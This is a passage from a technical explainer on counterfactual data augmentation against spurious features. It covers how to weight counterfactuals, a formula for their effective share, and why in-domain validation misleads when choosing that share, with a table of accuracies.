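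Coverage matters here, as it does for incomplete edits. In a test with cars, both the background and a nearby object correlated with the label. Worst-group accuracy was 56.7% with 256 pairs that varied only the background, 43.8% with 256 pairs that varied only the object, and 71.9% with 128 of each.

All these tests used images. The method would fail on label-flipping pairs, because the causal feature differs in every correct pair and would be among the first directions it removed. But some faulty flips could be useful, because a wrong-span edit changes the spurious feature and leaves the causal one alone. Someone who finds such edits while checking a dataset could restore the original label and use them as same-label pairs, although nobody seems to have tested this.

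Feder and colleagues also tested several levels of error, again with edits that keep the label. In their simulated data, the faulty rewrites shifted the spurious feature on average only 20%, 30% or 40% of the way to its new value, but they still mostly worked better than reweighting.

### Weighting counterfactuals and choosing their share

Someone with too many counterfactuals doesn't have to discard any. If each counterfactual counts *α* times as much as an original in the training loss, a set with a counterfactual share of *p* behaves in expectation like one with a share of

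*αp* / (1 − *p* + *αp*).

In the NLI data of Kaushik and colleagues, weighting each counterfactual by ½ lowers the counterfactuals' effective share from 80% to 67%, the balance point for three labels.

Giving every counterfactual the same lower weight reduces both the harm and the benefit. In the earlier example where one flip in five fails, lowering their effective share from 50% to 25% halves the damage to the causal feature but leaves half of the spurious association in place. Weighting each counterfactual by the quality of its edit could do better. Zhou, Wu and Ng (2023), in *Implicit Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Robust Learning*, vary the strength of augmentation by example. They alter a network's internal features instead of the text, and derive a loss that stands in for an unlimited number of altered copies. They report better robustness on images and text.

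Either way, someone has to choose the weight or the share, usually by trying several values and keeping the one that scores best on held-out data. If those data come from the same source as the training set, the spurious feature also helps predict their labels, so counterfactuals that weaken the model's reliance on it tend to lower the score. The linear model with perfect edits is an example of how misleading that score can be.

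| Counterfactual share | In-domain validation | Half in-domain, half out-of-domain | Out-of-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.1 | 84.1 | 76.0 |
| 20% | 90.0 | 86.3 | 82.6 |
| 50% | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

*Accuracy in percent, calculated for one causal and one spurious feature of equal strength.*

Training without counterfactuals scores best on in-domain validation data, although an equal mix would be 8 points more accurate on a new source. Even when half of the validation data come from the new source, the best-scoring share of counterfactuals is just under 20%.

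This may be partly why *CREST*, which chose its weight by in-domain accuracy, settled on only 0.01. A similar problem arises in choosing between methods. When Feder and colleagues trained models to divide clinical notes into sections, adding notes that a language model had generated without guidance gave the best score on the original hospital's data, but every method designed for new settings did better on notes from elsewhere.

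The best validation set is therefore a small labelled sample from another source, ideally one similar to where the classifier will be used. Held-out counterfactuals are weaker because a classifier can score well on them by learning the editors' favourite words. If the spurious feature is known, another option is to sort ordinary validation examples into groups, such as positive and negative horror reviews, and choose the share with the highest accuracy in the worst group. Bai and colleagues used this method for their bird and car data. When they instead weighted the validation data towards the training distribution, mixing the two kinds of car pair helped less.
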